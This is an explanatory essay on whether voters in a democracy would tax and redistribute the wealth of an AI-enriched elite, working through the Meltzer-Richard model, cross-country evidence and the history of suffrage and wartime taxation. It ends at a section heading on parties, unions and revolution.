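# Would voters force an AI-enriched elite to share its wealth?

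## What is the claim that voters would stop an AI elite?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may come to do much of the paid work that people do now. If it does, much of the income that workers now earn would go instead to the owners of the AI systems, the data centres that run them and the companies that sell them. Economists and political scientists have begun to ask what would happen in a democracy, where those owners would be a small minority of voters. One answer is that everyone else would vote to tax them and share out the money.

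Electoral correction is the process in which a majority uses elections to reverse a concentration of wealth or power. In this case, the majority would act against an AI-enriched elite, the small group that owns or controls advanced AI and receives most of the income it produces. The process takes place in a functioning democracy, meaning a state that holds free elections and obeys their results, with courts and officials that carry out the law. Dictatorships raise a different problem because their subjects can't use elections this way.

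### How income moves from wages to owners

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the part that goes to the owners of assets. A bakery might have $100 left after paying for flour and electricity. If $60 goes to the bakers in wages and $40 goes to whoever owns the shop and the ovens, the labour share is 60% and the capital share is 40%.

The American economy divides in roughly the same way. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) put the US labour share at around 60% for over a century and stress how little it has moved. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, the Princeton political scientist Carles Boix (2021) cites a series that falls from about 64% in the postwar decades to 58% from the mid-1980s onwards. The fall was steeper in industries that spend heavily on research, from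 80% in the mid-1970s to 60% in 2011. This drift towards owners predates modern AI.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still has to decide what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI differs because it can compete with people across nearly the whole range of mental work, including the new jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into. Suppose the bakery's owner rents a system that bakes, serves and keeps the books. The $60 that went to the bakers now goes partly to the owner as extra profit and partly to the company that supplies the system. In the extreme case, which economists call transformative AI, unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. Without redistribution, a narrow group such as the owners of AI labs and data centres would probably capture the gains,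 according to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026).

Economic growth alone does not protect workers from this. If AI doubles a country's income from 100 to 200 while the labour share drops from 60% to 20%, wages fall from 60 to 40 and the owners' income rises from 40 to 160. If the government then gives a quarter of the owners' income to the workers, workers end up with 80 and owners with 120, both more than they started with. These numbers are invented, but *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) derives the same result in a formal model. In that model, workers whom AI can replace lose wages in absolute terms as output grows, and a transfer can still leave every kind of worker better off.

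That model assumes that people work the same hours whatever the tax, so the transfer does not reduce output, which no real tax system can guarantee. The money comes from other workers, those whose skills AI makes more valuable. Similarly, under what Boix calls quasi-automation, which in 2021 he thought the most probable outcome, highly skilled employees gain alongside the owners and everyone else loses. The conflict is between owners and everyone else only under full automation, when firms employ no labour. The majority expected to vote for redistribution may therefore be smaller and more divided, at least for a time, than the picture of a few billionaires facing a whole nation suggests.

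Stock prices give some idea of how much wealth is already tied to AI. In *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, the market analyst Jim Bianco (2026) calculated that in October forty-one AI-related companies made up 48.68% of the market value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American firms. His list is generous, as it includes eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment.

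Market value is also a poor guide to who is rich, because ordinary savers own some of these shares. A Bloomberg review of more than 70 pension funds, summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *32万亿美元市值背后* (2026), found that about 44% of their stock investments, some $610 billion, were in technology companies. Ownership is widespread, but most savers own little. Elon Musk alone had roughly $700 billion in January 2026, according to an estimate given in *The Adolescence of Technology* by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Amodei compares this with the fortune of John D. Rockefeller, the richest industrialist of the late nineteenth century, which was about 2% of US GDP, or some $600 billion at the scale of today's economy. He expects AI to produce personal fortunes well into the trillions.

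### Losing leverage while keeping the vote

Whether the majority could take a share of such fortunes depends on what kind of power it has. The law grants formal power, such as a vote for mayor that counts as much as the richest resident's. Practical power comes from money, force, organisation or the ability to strike. Train drivers have it when they can stop a city from getting to work, regardless of their legal rights. The academic literature calls these two kinds *de jure* and *de facto* power.

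Ordinary people today have both kinds of power. Much of their practical power is leverage, the ability to withhold something rulers need, chiefly labour, taxes and military service. AI that replaces workers would weaken this leverage. A strike does nothing if machines can do the job, and a government that raises its money from AI companies has less to fear from angry wage earners.

Writers on the subject sometimes call people in this position "disenfranchised", which can mislead because the word normally means that someone's right to vote has been taken away. These people keep the right to vote, campaign, stand for office and have their ballots counted honestly, but they have lost their economic leverage. The dispute is over how much power the vote gives people who have nothing else to bargain with.

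### The case for expecting voters to act

The optimistic claim is that if AI makes a few people very rich and leaves most with little income, the losers will far outnumber the winners, so a party that promises to tax the winners could appeal to a large majority of voters. Rival parties could not ignore those voters for long. The tax would not depend on the generosity of the rich, because states can force people to pay. If the economy had grown as fast as AI's promoters hope, even a modest tax rate would raise a lot of money.

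The argument also holds that a billionaire's wealth is itself a kind of formal power. It consists mostly of legal titles, which have value because courts uphold them and police enforce the courts' decisions. The owner of a data centre therefore depends on the state, as a pensioner does, and in a democracy the voters choose who runs the state. AI might even give voters more control over it. Laws now pass through thousands of officials who can delay, reinterpret or quietly ignore them, and AI systems that reliably followed lawful instructions would leave less room for that. On this view, there is no reason to expect AI to weaken the formal power of voters but not that of shareholders.

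Some writers treat it as nearly self-evident that voters would stop an AI elite. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, responds to the worry about an AI oligarchy by arguing that the returns from automation must go somewhere, that governments can redistribute them, and that humans "will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI". On online forums where AI researchers and policy writers debate the issue, the claim appears as a single line saying that people in healthy democracies could vote their way out, which depends heavily on those democracies being healthy.

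Boix treats democracy as an equilibrium, a state that lasts because nobody with the power to upset it would gain by doing so. People who lose an election accept the result as long as they expect to do better under elections than under the alternative, after accounting for what they would lose by imposing it. An economic shock can disturb this balance. Growing inequality leads the majority to demand higher taxes, which gives the rich, who would pay them, more reason to prefer another system.

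Elections can restore the balance, a process Boix calls re-equilibration. A shock such as automation harms a large part of the electorate, including the decisive voter, whose support determines who wins. In the simplest models this is the median voter, the person in the middle when all voters are ranked by income or preference. Politicians who want to keep their seats have to respond to that voter's troubles. They might pay for retraining, redistribute income, or pass laws that hold the technology back. If the policies work, hardship and social conflict ease, and people on all sides again have reason to put up with democracy.

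Boix attaches two conditions. First, the shock must not be "too abrupt or large". He sets no threshold, but a sudden shock could outpace the political response, because elections come years apart and a new programme takes even longer to reach the people it is meant for. Second, politicians must remain accountable to the public, "uncaptured by specific individuals or economic sectors". He sees AI's owners as a threat to this accountability because they could spend their growing income on campaign contributions and lobbying, or press for laws that shut out competitors.

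History partly supports Boix. By his count, 69 democracies collapsed into dictatorship between 1800 and 2007, half of them in countries with incomes below $2,500 a head and none in a country above $10,000. Rich democracies have survived many shocks, but none that made most workers unnecessary, so the record is better evidence of their general resilience than of how they would handle this danger. Boix himself notes that twentieth-century employers also gained from public spending on schools and health, because they needed capable workers. AI firms that hire only a fraction of the labour force may see no use in such spending and resist it, while voters without good jobs may want plain cash transfers. Redistribution might then lack the business support it once had.

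### The opposing claim

The pessimists argue that the vote depends on rulers needing the people, and that once rulers no longer need them, it will stop working or disappear. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue this by comparison with rentier states, which get most of their income from an asset such as oil and little from taxing their people's work. Kulveit and colleagues think people might keep voting but lose influence over the decisions that matter. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes elites who no longer have a reason to support a basic income or democratic institutions. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with very bad consequences.

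Several people in the debate hold parts of both views. Drago and Laine think a stable, effective democracy can override the interests of its elites, but they doubt that good institutions would last if citizens lost their economic leverage. Amodei warns fellow billionaires that if they oppose a well-designed tax they will "inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob", which assumes the public will keep the power to impose one. Later in the essay he writes that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the economy's need for the population, and that the social contract may fail when that need ends. The two statements are consistent if the public is strong early in the transition and weak later, in which case the outcome depends heavily on when the public acts.

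In *AI's economic peril to democracy*, Stephanie Bell and Anton Korinek (2024) describe a spiral in which inequality gives elites more influence and feeds public discontent, and the weakened democracies then do less to reduce inequality. They still think reforms to taxation, labour law and campaign finance could prevent it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the journalist Chris Dorrell, for *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, that governments might tolerate enormous economic change for the sake of some long-term benefit. She leaves open whether they would answer to the public or to other interests once people demanded something different.

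### Five conditions for electoral correction

The two camps often talk past each other because "voters would stop it" bundles several predictions together. For electoral correction to succeed, all of the following have to hold:

1. A majority of voters must want to redistribute the elite's wealth, and must care enough to choose a government on that basis.
2. The government they elect must enact the policy, even when the elite spends heavily to prevent it.
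3. The state must be able to collect the tax from owners who can move, hide or relabel their assets.
4. The elite must comply with the law and not use its practical power to overturn it.
5. All of this must happen before consolidation, the point after which voting can no longer reverse the elite's position.

The claim fails if any one of its five conditions fails, so it can be unlikely even when each condition is likely. If each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

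The chances affect one another, though. A landslide for redistribution would make it harder for legislators to back away and riskier for the elite to resist. But in the spiral that Bell and Korinek describe, each failure to redistribute makes the next attempt harder, because it leaves the elite with more money to fight it. Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. Boix argues that owners accept democracy more readily when their assets can escape the tax collector, and he expects AI to make assets more mobile. That would make the elite more likely to comply with election results, but a majority's tax would be less likely to raise any money.

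## How much would a self-interested majority vote to take?

Elections can make the elite share its wealth only if a majority wants that wealth. The standard economic model of how much a purely selfish majority would want comes from *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (1981). Meltzer and Richard built it to explain why taxes and public spending had grown for decades in countries with elected governments. In the model, the amount depends on how far the typical voter's income lies below the average and how much the tax damages the economy, and AI would change both.

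### The Meltzer-Richard model

The government in this model takes the same percentage of everyone's earnings and pays the proceeds back in equal amounts. In a country of five people who earn 20, 50, 75, 105 and 250, the mean income is 100 and the median is 75. A 10% tax raises 50, so each person receives 10. The person earning 75 pays 7.5 and gains 2.5 overall, while the person earning 250 pays 25 and loses 15. In real income distributions too, a few very high incomes pull the mean above the median, so more than half of voters gain from the exchange.

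If the tax did no harm, the person on 75 would vote for a rate of 100% and end up with 100. The idea that votes for the poor lead to redistribution is at least as old as Alexis de Tocqueville, but Meltzer and Richard complain that in its plain form it "explains too much", because nothing stops the majority from equalising all incomes. They add that people who keep less of their pay work fewer hours, and some stop working and live on the payment. Voters foresee this, so they raise the tax only until another percentage point would bring in no more per head than it costs them.

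The median voter decides the tax rate because the rate people prefer falls steadily as their income rises. The median voter and everyone richer would oppose any rate higher than the median voter wants, the median voter and everyone poorer would oppose any lower rate, and either group is a majority. So only the median voter's preferred rate beats every alternative, although, as Meltzer and Richard note, nearly everyone else would prefer a different one.

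### A simple version and a worked example

A simplified version keeps this logic and fits on one line. Let *y* be a voter's income, *Y* the mean income and *t* the tax rate. The voter keeps (1 − *t*)*y*. Without any damage the equal payment would be *tY*, but the tax destroys some income on the way, so the payment is only (*t* − *ct*²/2)*Y*. The number *c* measures how much taxing shrinks the economy. With *c* = 1, a 10% tax destroys 0.5% of mean income, a 20% tax 2% and a 50% tax 12.5%. The loss grows with the square of the rate, a common rule of thumb in public finance. The voter ends up with:

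(1 − *t*)*y* + (*t* − *ct*²/2)*Y*

A small rise in the tax costs the voter *y* and adds (1 − *ct*)*Y* to the payment. The voter stops where the two are equal, which gives the preferred rate:

*t* = (1 − *y*/*Y*)/*c*

A voter with the mean income wants no tax, while a voter with no income wants the rate that raises the most revenue, *t* = 1/*c*. In the original model, a decisive voter who doesn't work also wants the revenue-maximizing rate.

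Now suppose that AI leaves the mean at 100 but changes the five incomes to 2, 5, 10, 23 and 460. The median falls from 75% of the mean to 10%.

| Median voter's income (mean = 100) | *c* | Preferred tax | Equal payment | Voter ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1 | 25% | 21.9 | 78.1 |
| 75 | 3 | 8% | 7.3 | 76.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 90% | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 16.5 | 23.5 |

With *c* = 1, the voter wants a 90% tax even though it destroys about 40% of the country's income, because the voter had only a small share of that income. The tax leaves the richest person with 95.5, down from 460. With *c* = 3, the voter stops at 30%, close to the 33% at which revenue peaks, and the richest person still has 338.5, about fourteen times as much as the median voter. A majority could therefore get exactly the tax it wanted and still leave the elite with most of what it had.

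In both AI cases, the median voter is worse off than before AI, whatever the vote. But if the economy is ten times larger, the mean income is 1,000 and the median 100, and the voter ends up with 505 when *c* = 1 or 235 when *c* = 3. Even without any tax, the voter has 100, more than the 75 before AI. The preferred tax rates are still 90% and 30%, because the voter always wants more income and the formula depends only on the ratio of the two incomes.

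Real voters might settle for a lower tax than the model's selfish voter would choose. Suppose that in the tenfold economy the median income falls to 20, which is 2% of the mean. A tax of about 6% would return the median voter to the original income of 75, whether *c* is 1 or 3. The selfish voter would choose 98% if *c* is 1 and 33% if *c* is 3.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* shows the same split in how the tax on workers who gain from AI changes as the technology improves. If the aim is only to keep displaced workers at their old level of consumption, the tax rises, peaks and then falls, because the fixed sum they need becomes a smaller share of the winners' income as that income grows. The tax has to keep rising if the aim is for all workers to gain equally. How much a majority would demand therefore depends heavily on whether people compare themselves with their own past or with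 the owners.

### The cost of taxing when machines do the work

Meltzer and Richard's model contains no capital, so all the damage from the tax comes from people choosing to work less. That damage would disappear if machines did the work anyway, which might suggest that *c* would fall towards zero. At any *c* below 0.9, a voter with a tenth of the mean income would prefer the maximum tax rate of 100%.

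Capital can also respond to taxes, because investors may decline to fund the next data centre. How much it responds depends on which part of the owners' income the state taxes. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, separate the normal return, which is the minimum that persuades someone to invest, from rent, which is anything above that. If a company would build a data centre for a return of 8% but earns 30% because it has no serious rival, the other 22 percentage points are rent. The state could take nearly all of the 22 points without losing the data centre, but if it takes part of the 8, the company may not build. Rent is hard to identify in practice, because a return of 30% may also be fair compensation for the risk that the investment would fail.

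*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) provides a case where *c* is low. In its model, firms choose how much work to automate, and a proportional tax on their profits doesn't change that choice. A firm that prefers a profit of 12 to one of 10 will still prefer 6 to 5 after a 50% tax. This result applies to how firms use existing technology. Most of the worry about *c* is about whether investors would fund the next generation of technology, which the result doesn't settle.

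Korinek and Lockwood would rather tax spending. A consumption tax at the same rate every year gives nobody a reason to save less, because people pay that rate whenever they spend the money. In their model of an economy without labour, this tax could rise without limit, until the government's equal payments alone determined what each person consumed, which corresponds to *c* = 0. They treat this as a limiting case, because high rates would push people towards evasion, black markets and making things at home. Those responses would be the main source of *c*.

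Taxes on wages can't fill the gap. Korinek and Lockwood derive the largest share of national income that a wage tax can raise:

(1 − *α*)/(1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is the capital share and *ε* measures how strongly people cut their hours when they keep less of their pay. If *ε* is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of national income when the capital share is 40%. When the capital share is 90%, the maximum is below 10%, even at a tax rate of 95%.

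*c* also depends on the time horizon. It is small over one year, because the data centres already exist and their owners can't unbuild them, but it may be large over twenty, because a country that seizes the returns will find few people willing to build more. The voter in the 1981 model lives in a single period and never faces this problem. Strulik gave the model a capital stock that grows over time, and found that the median voter's incentive to tax rises as further accumulation adds less to productivity. By that logic, voters who look ahead would vote for lower taxes while new AI investment still added a lot to productivity, which may be when the elite's fortune grows fastest.

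Korinek and Lockwood calculate the tax rate this patience implies. They consider a later stage in which the owners of AI, or the AI systems themselves, reinvest most of what they earn and consume little that the state can tax. The state then has to tax the capital itself, which is like deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest. In their simplest case, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4%. The tax falls on the whole stock of capital, including that year's yield, so if capital yields 20% a year, the tax takes about a quarter of the yield. If people are less willing to put off consumption, the rate rises to 11%, or about two-thirds of the yield. Both are well short of the 90% in the example above, but they assume a planner who maximises human welfare over all future years, and elections don't guarantee such a planner.

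### Choosing the wrong tax

A majority could set a high tax rate and still raise little if what it taxed later stopped earning much. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* compares proposals on this point. Its model divides AI-driven production into software, which supplies the instructions, and physical capital such as chips and robots, which carries them out. Software is easy to copy and keeps improving, so it becomes abundant, while chips and robots stay scarce. Once AI can do every essential task, physical capital's share of income approaches 100%, and the shares of human work and AI services approach zero.

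A tax on AI services, such as a charge on each token (the small pieces of text that language models read and write), could work well at first. Ownership of AI services is more concentrated than ownership of capital in general, and AI's share of income may surge before the hardware shortage takes effect. In the long run, the tax applies to a share of income that shrinks towards zero. A general tax on capital keeps working as long as voters index the payments to capital income, and at a rate of 100% it would equalise incomes even though a few people still owned all the machines. The paper deliberately leaves out how people respond to taxes, so it helps with choosing a tax but doesn't provide an estimate of *c*.

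The ownership figures it cites show why the base matters. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If income followed the ownership of capital, it would be far more unequal than wages have ever made it. Trammell and Patel conclude in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that under full automation, a global and highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich became more generous than they have ever been. The tax would have to be global because owners can move capital abroad.

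Early in the transition, a tax on AI profits alone may raise too little to compensate displaced workers. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* also covers a monopolist that controls AI production. When AI first spreads, the monopolist's profit grows more slowly than the displaced workers' losses, so the government must also tax the well-paid workers who help to build AI. Later the profits exceed the losses, and a profit tax is enough. A party that promised to tax only AI companies might therefore disappoint its voters at the start.

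### What the model takes for granted

The formula describes what one voter would choose if that choice became law. It assumes that the government obeys the vote, that owners pay without moving their assets or trying to overturn the result, and that politics is about a single issue. *Redistribution Without a Median Voter* (Iversen and Goplerud, 2018) reviews models that drop the last assumption. If voters also care about immigration or religion, for example, a party that opposes the tax can win poor people's votes on those issues.

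Full turnout is another assumption, but poorer citizens often vote less. If the two poorest people in the original five stay at home, the median voter among the other three earns 105, which is more than the mean, and votes for no tax. Extreme inequality makes the same two absences matter much less after AI. The median voter then earns 23 and, with *c* = 1, still wants a tax of 77%.

The model's voters are also selfish, with no views on fairness, and they know how much damage a tax would do. Meltzer and Richard concede that people know little about particular programmes, but argue that nobody needs such detail to notice that taxes have risen. Voters in an AI economy would need to know more, because they would have to judge the value of *c*, on which economists disagree. Persuading the median voter that *c* was 3 instead of 1 would cut that voter's preferred tax from 90% to 30% without changing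 the voter's goals.

The flat tax is even less realistic. A majority could exempt itself and tax only the owners. The median voter would then lose nothing from a higher rate and would vote for the rate that raises the most revenue. But some people who don't work own assets. Meltzer and Richard observe that a pensioner with a large property income has reason to support taxes on wages and oppose taxes on property. Retired people who live off AI shares might side with the elite for the same reason.

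### Do more unequal democracies redistribute more?

If the model is right, governments should redistribute more where the mean income is further above the median. Huber, Machtei and Stephens (2023), in *Testing Theories of Redistribution*, checked this in 21 rich democracies between 1969 and 2019, using 504 observations, each covering one country in one year. They measured how far taxes and benefits reduced the Gini coefficient among working-age households. They found a strong relationship in the opposite direction, with more unequal democracies redistributing less. This held after they controlled for unemployment, immigration, trade, turnout and several other factors. They found the same result when they extended the data to 589 observations in the published version, *Goodbye to Meltzer-Richard* (2025), and they take it as a refutation of the model's premise.

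Poorer countries show a similar pattern. Enami and Lustig (2025), in *Income Redistribution Around the Globe*, studied 77 countries, over 90% of them low- or middle-income. Governments redistributed more where middle incomes were closer to top incomes, and democracies redistributed less than non-democracies. Within the United States, *Does the median voter model explain the size of government?* found little support for the prediction in state data from 1979 to 1991, unlike Meltzer and Richard's own earlier test. Luo (2021), in *Inequality and the size of US state government*, also reports that state data contradict the prediction.

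Many older tests compare inequality before taxes with how much taxes reduce it, which is calculated from the same pre-tax figure. If a survey overstates pre-tax inequality, it therefore overstates redistribution too, and the two appear to rise together. *The Determinants of Redistribution around the World* found that this bias can be substantial. But it makes the model look better than it is, so it can't easily explain a negative result.

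Reverse causation is a more serious objection. Fisher-Post and Gethin (2023), in *Government Redistribution and Development*, also found lower pre-tax inequality in countries that redistribute more, and suggest that redistributive policy may itself affect market incomes. Public schooling, for instance, could narrow pay gaps a generation later. If so, Sweden might combine low pre-tax inequality with high redistribution because its voters demanded a lot of redistribution long ago, which would fit the model reasonably well.

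The tests also mostly compare countries, whereas the question about AI concerns a sharp rise in inequality within one country. In the data of Huber and colleagues, fixed differences between countries account for 78% of the variation in redistribution, and differences between years for only 8%. The evidence on change over time is mixed. *Mitigating the gap between the rich and the poor* reports that market incomes have grown more unequal in almost all advanced countries since the 1980s and that redistribution has increased significantly over recent decades, as the model predicts. Huber and colleagues describe redistribution among working-age households as stagnant or declining. Their measure excludes pensions, which may explain part of the difference. *On the size of US government* adds saving and capital to the model and predicts total transfers close to those that postwar America actually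 paid.

None of these rich democracies had a median household income close to a tenth of the mean, so the tests can't rule out that a shock of that size would move voters when smaller gaps did not. But they are evidence against the idea that a wider gap by itself produces a larger response.

The shape of inequality might matter as well as its size. AI could push the middle class down towards the poor and away from the rich, and one theory predicts that the middle class would then side with the poor. Huber and colleagues found no such effect on redistribution as a whole, but found more generous sickness and unemployment benefits where middle earners were closer to the bottom than to the top. Electoral rules may also matter. Iversen and Soskice (2006) argue that proportional representation leads to more redistribution because a middle-class party can bargain with a party of the poor over a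 tax on the rich. In a two-party system, middle-class voters may fear that a left-wing government will tax them too.

Turnout had the largest positive effect in the data of Huber and colleagues, followed by the share of workers in unions and then by long periods of left-wing government. They argue that income inequality becomes inequality of political influence unless people with less money organise. The rich fund campaigns and lobbyists, while poorer citizens in unequal countries take less interest in politics and vote less. Unions have done the most to offset this, but they recruit their members at work. If AI replaced those workers, the median voter would want a higher tax, but the unions that have helped turn such demands into law would shrink.

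## Have voters forced the rich to share before?

Comparisons between existing democracies suggest that a wide income gap does not produce much redistribution on its own. Many countries once limited the vote to men with property, so we can also test the idea against history. If voting power makes the rich share, taxes and public spending should have risen when poorer men, and later women, gained the vote.

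### What followed when more people could vote

Most of the studies reviewed in *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2015) found that taxes and government spending rose when voting rights expanded. Aidt and Jensen followed ten Western countries from 1860 to 1938 and found that governments taxed and spent a larger share of national income as more adults gained the vote. The economic historian Peter Lindert studied social spending between 1880 and 1930 across Europe, North America and several other countries. He concluded that it had been so low before the twentieth century mainly because so few people had a political voice.

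Something else, such as the growth of industry, might have caused both the wider vote and the higher spending. Aidt and Jensen tried to rule this out by looking at revolutionary events in other countries. An uprising in one country can frighten the rulers of another into widening the vote, but it shouldn't otherwise change that country's budget. They still found that a wider vote raised government spending in Western Europe between 1820 and 1913 when they used only the extensions of the vote that such scares could explain. Acemoglu and colleagues aren't fully convinced, because a revolution abroad might affect budgets in other ways. For instance, a frightened government could spend more on the poor without letting them vote.

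Votes for women had a separate effect. Lindert found that social spending rose further where women could vote. In the United States, Lott and Kenny found that state revenue and spending per person rose as women gained the vote between 1870 and 1940. Miller found that health spending also rose and that infant mortality fell significantly.

The rich did not necessarily pay for this. Aidt and Jensen found that extending the vote lowered direct taxes, such as those on income and property, and raised indirect taxes on purchases, which take a larger share of a poor household's income. Aidt, Daunton and Dutta found that giving the middle class the vote in local elections in nineteenth-century Britain often reduced spending on public services, because middle-class property owners paid much of the cost.

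### New democracies since 1960

Acemoglu and colleagues also ran their own test on more recent data, classifying 184 countries as democratic or not in each year from 1960 to 2010. They compared each country's taxes before and after it became a democracy or stopped being one, adjusting for changes affecting all countries at the time. Their main tax estimates cover 128 countries and 92 such changes.

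Acemoglu and colleagues found that democracy was associated with a long-run increase of about 16% in tax revenue as a share of GDP. A country that collected 15.8% of GDP, the average for non-democracies in their sample, would end up collecting about 18%. The increase peaked about fifteen years after a country became democratic. Taxes had not been rising beforehand, which makes it less likely that the increase just continued an earlier trend. But the researchers don't claim that democracy caused the increase, because some other change might have led to both.

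They found no robust fall in inequality. Their estimates of the long-run fall in the Gini coefficient (on a scale from 0 to 100) after taxes and benefits include 1.1 and 3.1 points, depending on the statistical method, and neither is distinguishable from zero. But the data on inequality are poorer than the data on taxes, and these two estimates use only 47 and 31 changes of regime. A fall of three points would matter, so these estimates don't rule out a meaningful effect.

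An earlier study by Dani Rodrik had looked more encouraging, finding that manufacturing wages were higher in democracies and that workers there received a larger share of national income. Acemoglu and colleagues reproduced the wage result with their own measure of democracy and estimated that democracy raised wages by about 8%. But Rodrik had averaged both wages and democracy over five-year periods, so some of the wages came before the democracy that was supposed to explain them. When Acemoglu and colleagues measured democracy at the start of each period, the effect shrank to about 2% and was no longer statistically significant.

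### Why higher taxes may not reduce inequality

Acemoglu and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap between the tax result and the inequality result. One is captured democracy, in which elections are free but an elite's practical power sets policy. An elite that loses formal power when others gain the vote may spend more on lobbying, influencing parties or controlling the local police until it has recovered the power it lost. Consistent with this, they found that inequality tended to rise after democratisation in countries where a few people owned most of the land. They expect capture to be worse where the elite has more to lose, and the owners of AI would have a lot to lose.

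New democracies also open up jobs and businesses that the old regime had reserved for a few. Apartheid South Africa kept black workers out of skilled occupations. Once the restrictions ended, some black South Africans did much better than others, which probably helps explain why inequality rose after 1994. Long-established democracies have already gone through this change, so it is weak evidence of how they would respond to AI.

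The third explanation is that the middle class may keep the money. Suppose one person earns 28, six people earn 10 each and three earn 4 each. The six are a majority, so they can pass a 20% tax on everyone and divide the proceeds among themselves. They end up with 11.3 each, the rich person with 22.4 and the poor with 3.2 each. The rich are now closer to the middle but the poor are further behind it, so overall inequality could rise or fall. Economists call this pattern Director's law, after Aaron Director, who argued that democracies take from both the rich and the poor to benefit the middle class.

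AI would weaken this effect if it left most people with little income of their own, because nearly all the money would then have to come from the elite. In the model Acemoglu and colleagues use, democracy is more likely to reduce inequality when the rich have a larger share of income and little can be taken from the poor. A majority could still exclude people from the payments, for example by paying only former employees.

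Dorsch and Maarek (2019), in *Democratization and the Conditional Dynamics of Income Distribution*, suggest that the average combines two opposite effects. They found that very unequal dictatorships became more equal after democratisation, while egalitarian ones became less equal. This gives some support to the idea that voters respond to extreme inequality, but the change came mainly through market earnings and much less through taxes and benefits. A government that opens schools and occupations to poor people can raise their earnings this way only if employers still want their work.

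### Steep taxes on the rich came with mass war

Total tax revenue is a poor measure of what the richest people pay. In *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, Scheve and Stasavage collected the top rates of income and inheritance tax in twenty countries, mostly in Western Europe and North America, from 1800 to 2013. These are the rates the law applied to the last dollar of a very large income or estate. In the six countries with long records of what people actually paid, the top rates were usually a good guide to those payments.

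Before 1914, top income tax rates never exceeded 10% and inheritance tax rates never exceeded 15%, as Scheve explained in Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*. Countries that raised mass armies for the First World War then adopted top income tax rates above 70%. According to Michigan Radio's account of the research, Canada introduced a federal income tax in 1917 with a top rate of 21.9% and raised that rate to 72.5% by 1920, while France raised its top rate from 2% in 1915 to 50% in 1919. Rates rose less in neutral countries and in those that mobilised fewer troops.

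The vote alone did not make governments tax the rich heavily. The countries that first let all men vote were not the first to impose high taxes on the rich. Scheve and Stasavage found the same pattern for inheritance taxes, which need far less administration than income taxes, so a shortage of officials in early democracies probably doesn't explain it. They also found little sign that universal suffrage raised taxes on the rich even where ballots were secret, elections were direct or there were fewer constitutional obstacles. Governments did not generally raise top rates when inequality was high, although high top rates did tend to reduce inequality later.

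Juliana Londoño Vélez reached a similar conclusion for a large sample of OECD countries, in a study whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015). She found that mass-mobilisation wars, defined as those in which more than 2% of the population served, caused substantial increases in top tax rates. Her study draws partly on earlier data from Scheve and Stasavage, so it isn't a fully independent check.

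The growth of government can't explain the pattern either. In the countries that Scheve and Stasavage studied, average tax revenue rose from 9% of GDP in 1900 to 20% in 1950, while top rates rose sharply. Government revenue then kept rising, to 43% of GDP, while top rates fell. Voters in the second half of the century got a much larger state without especially heavy taxes on the rich, because ordinary workers paid for much of it. That would not be possible in an AI economy. Korinek and Lockwood's formula for wage taxes implies that a state can't fund itself from workers who earn only a tenth of national income.

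### The compensation argument

Scheve and Stasavage think war changed what people considered fair. In peacetime, supporters of higher taxes on the rich usually argue from ability to pay, since a millionaire misses a dollar less than a clerk does. Opponents reply that equal treatment means one rate for everyone. Neither side persuades the other, and the rich usually pay rates not much higher than other people's.

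Mass war gave supporters of higher taxes a better argument. The state conscripted young men but not capital, whose owners profited from wartime orders, and a heavy tax on the rich would make up for this unequal treatment. Britain's Labour Party called for a "conscription of wealth" to match the conscription of men. *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2015) gives the example of a 1914 speech by Lloyd George, then Britain's finance minister, who said that men who could not volunteer would not "grudge a fair share of their possessions". Even people who believed in equal treatment could accept this reasoning, and parties of the right had to give ground to stay electable.

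The argument weakened as the wars receded, which may be why top rates eventually fell. It also helps explain why the United States could cut taxes on the rich during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, when volunteers did the fighting and most Americans made no sacrifice for the rich to match.

The evidence linking mass war to high top tax rates is stronger than the evidence that fairness explains the link. A review of the book from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts the link but finds the case for the fairness explanation weak. Governments also needed money, although they could have raised it with a flatter tax. And they needed millions of people to fight and make weapons, which gave those people leverage regardless of what anyone thought was fair. *The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited* adds that countries whose factories and other capital had suffered severe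 war damage raised top rates much less, because they wanted owners to rebuild. Their citizens had made great sacrifices too, so a sense of unfairness was not enough to bring large tax increases on the rich when a country badly needed investment. AI companies could make a similar case against high taxes if voters believed that national security or growth depended on building more data centres.

Whether fairness or leverage raised taxes on the rich matters a great deal for AI. If it was fairness, a future majority might revive the argument without a war. According to The New Rambler's *Taxation as Compensation*, the book predicts that taxes on the rich will rise only if campaigners find new arguments of this kind. One could be that the state had asked workers to accept losing their jobs so that the country could lead in AI, while the owners of AI collected the profits. If it was leverage, the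 same argument would have less force when made by people the state no longer needed.

### Parties, unions and the fear of revolution

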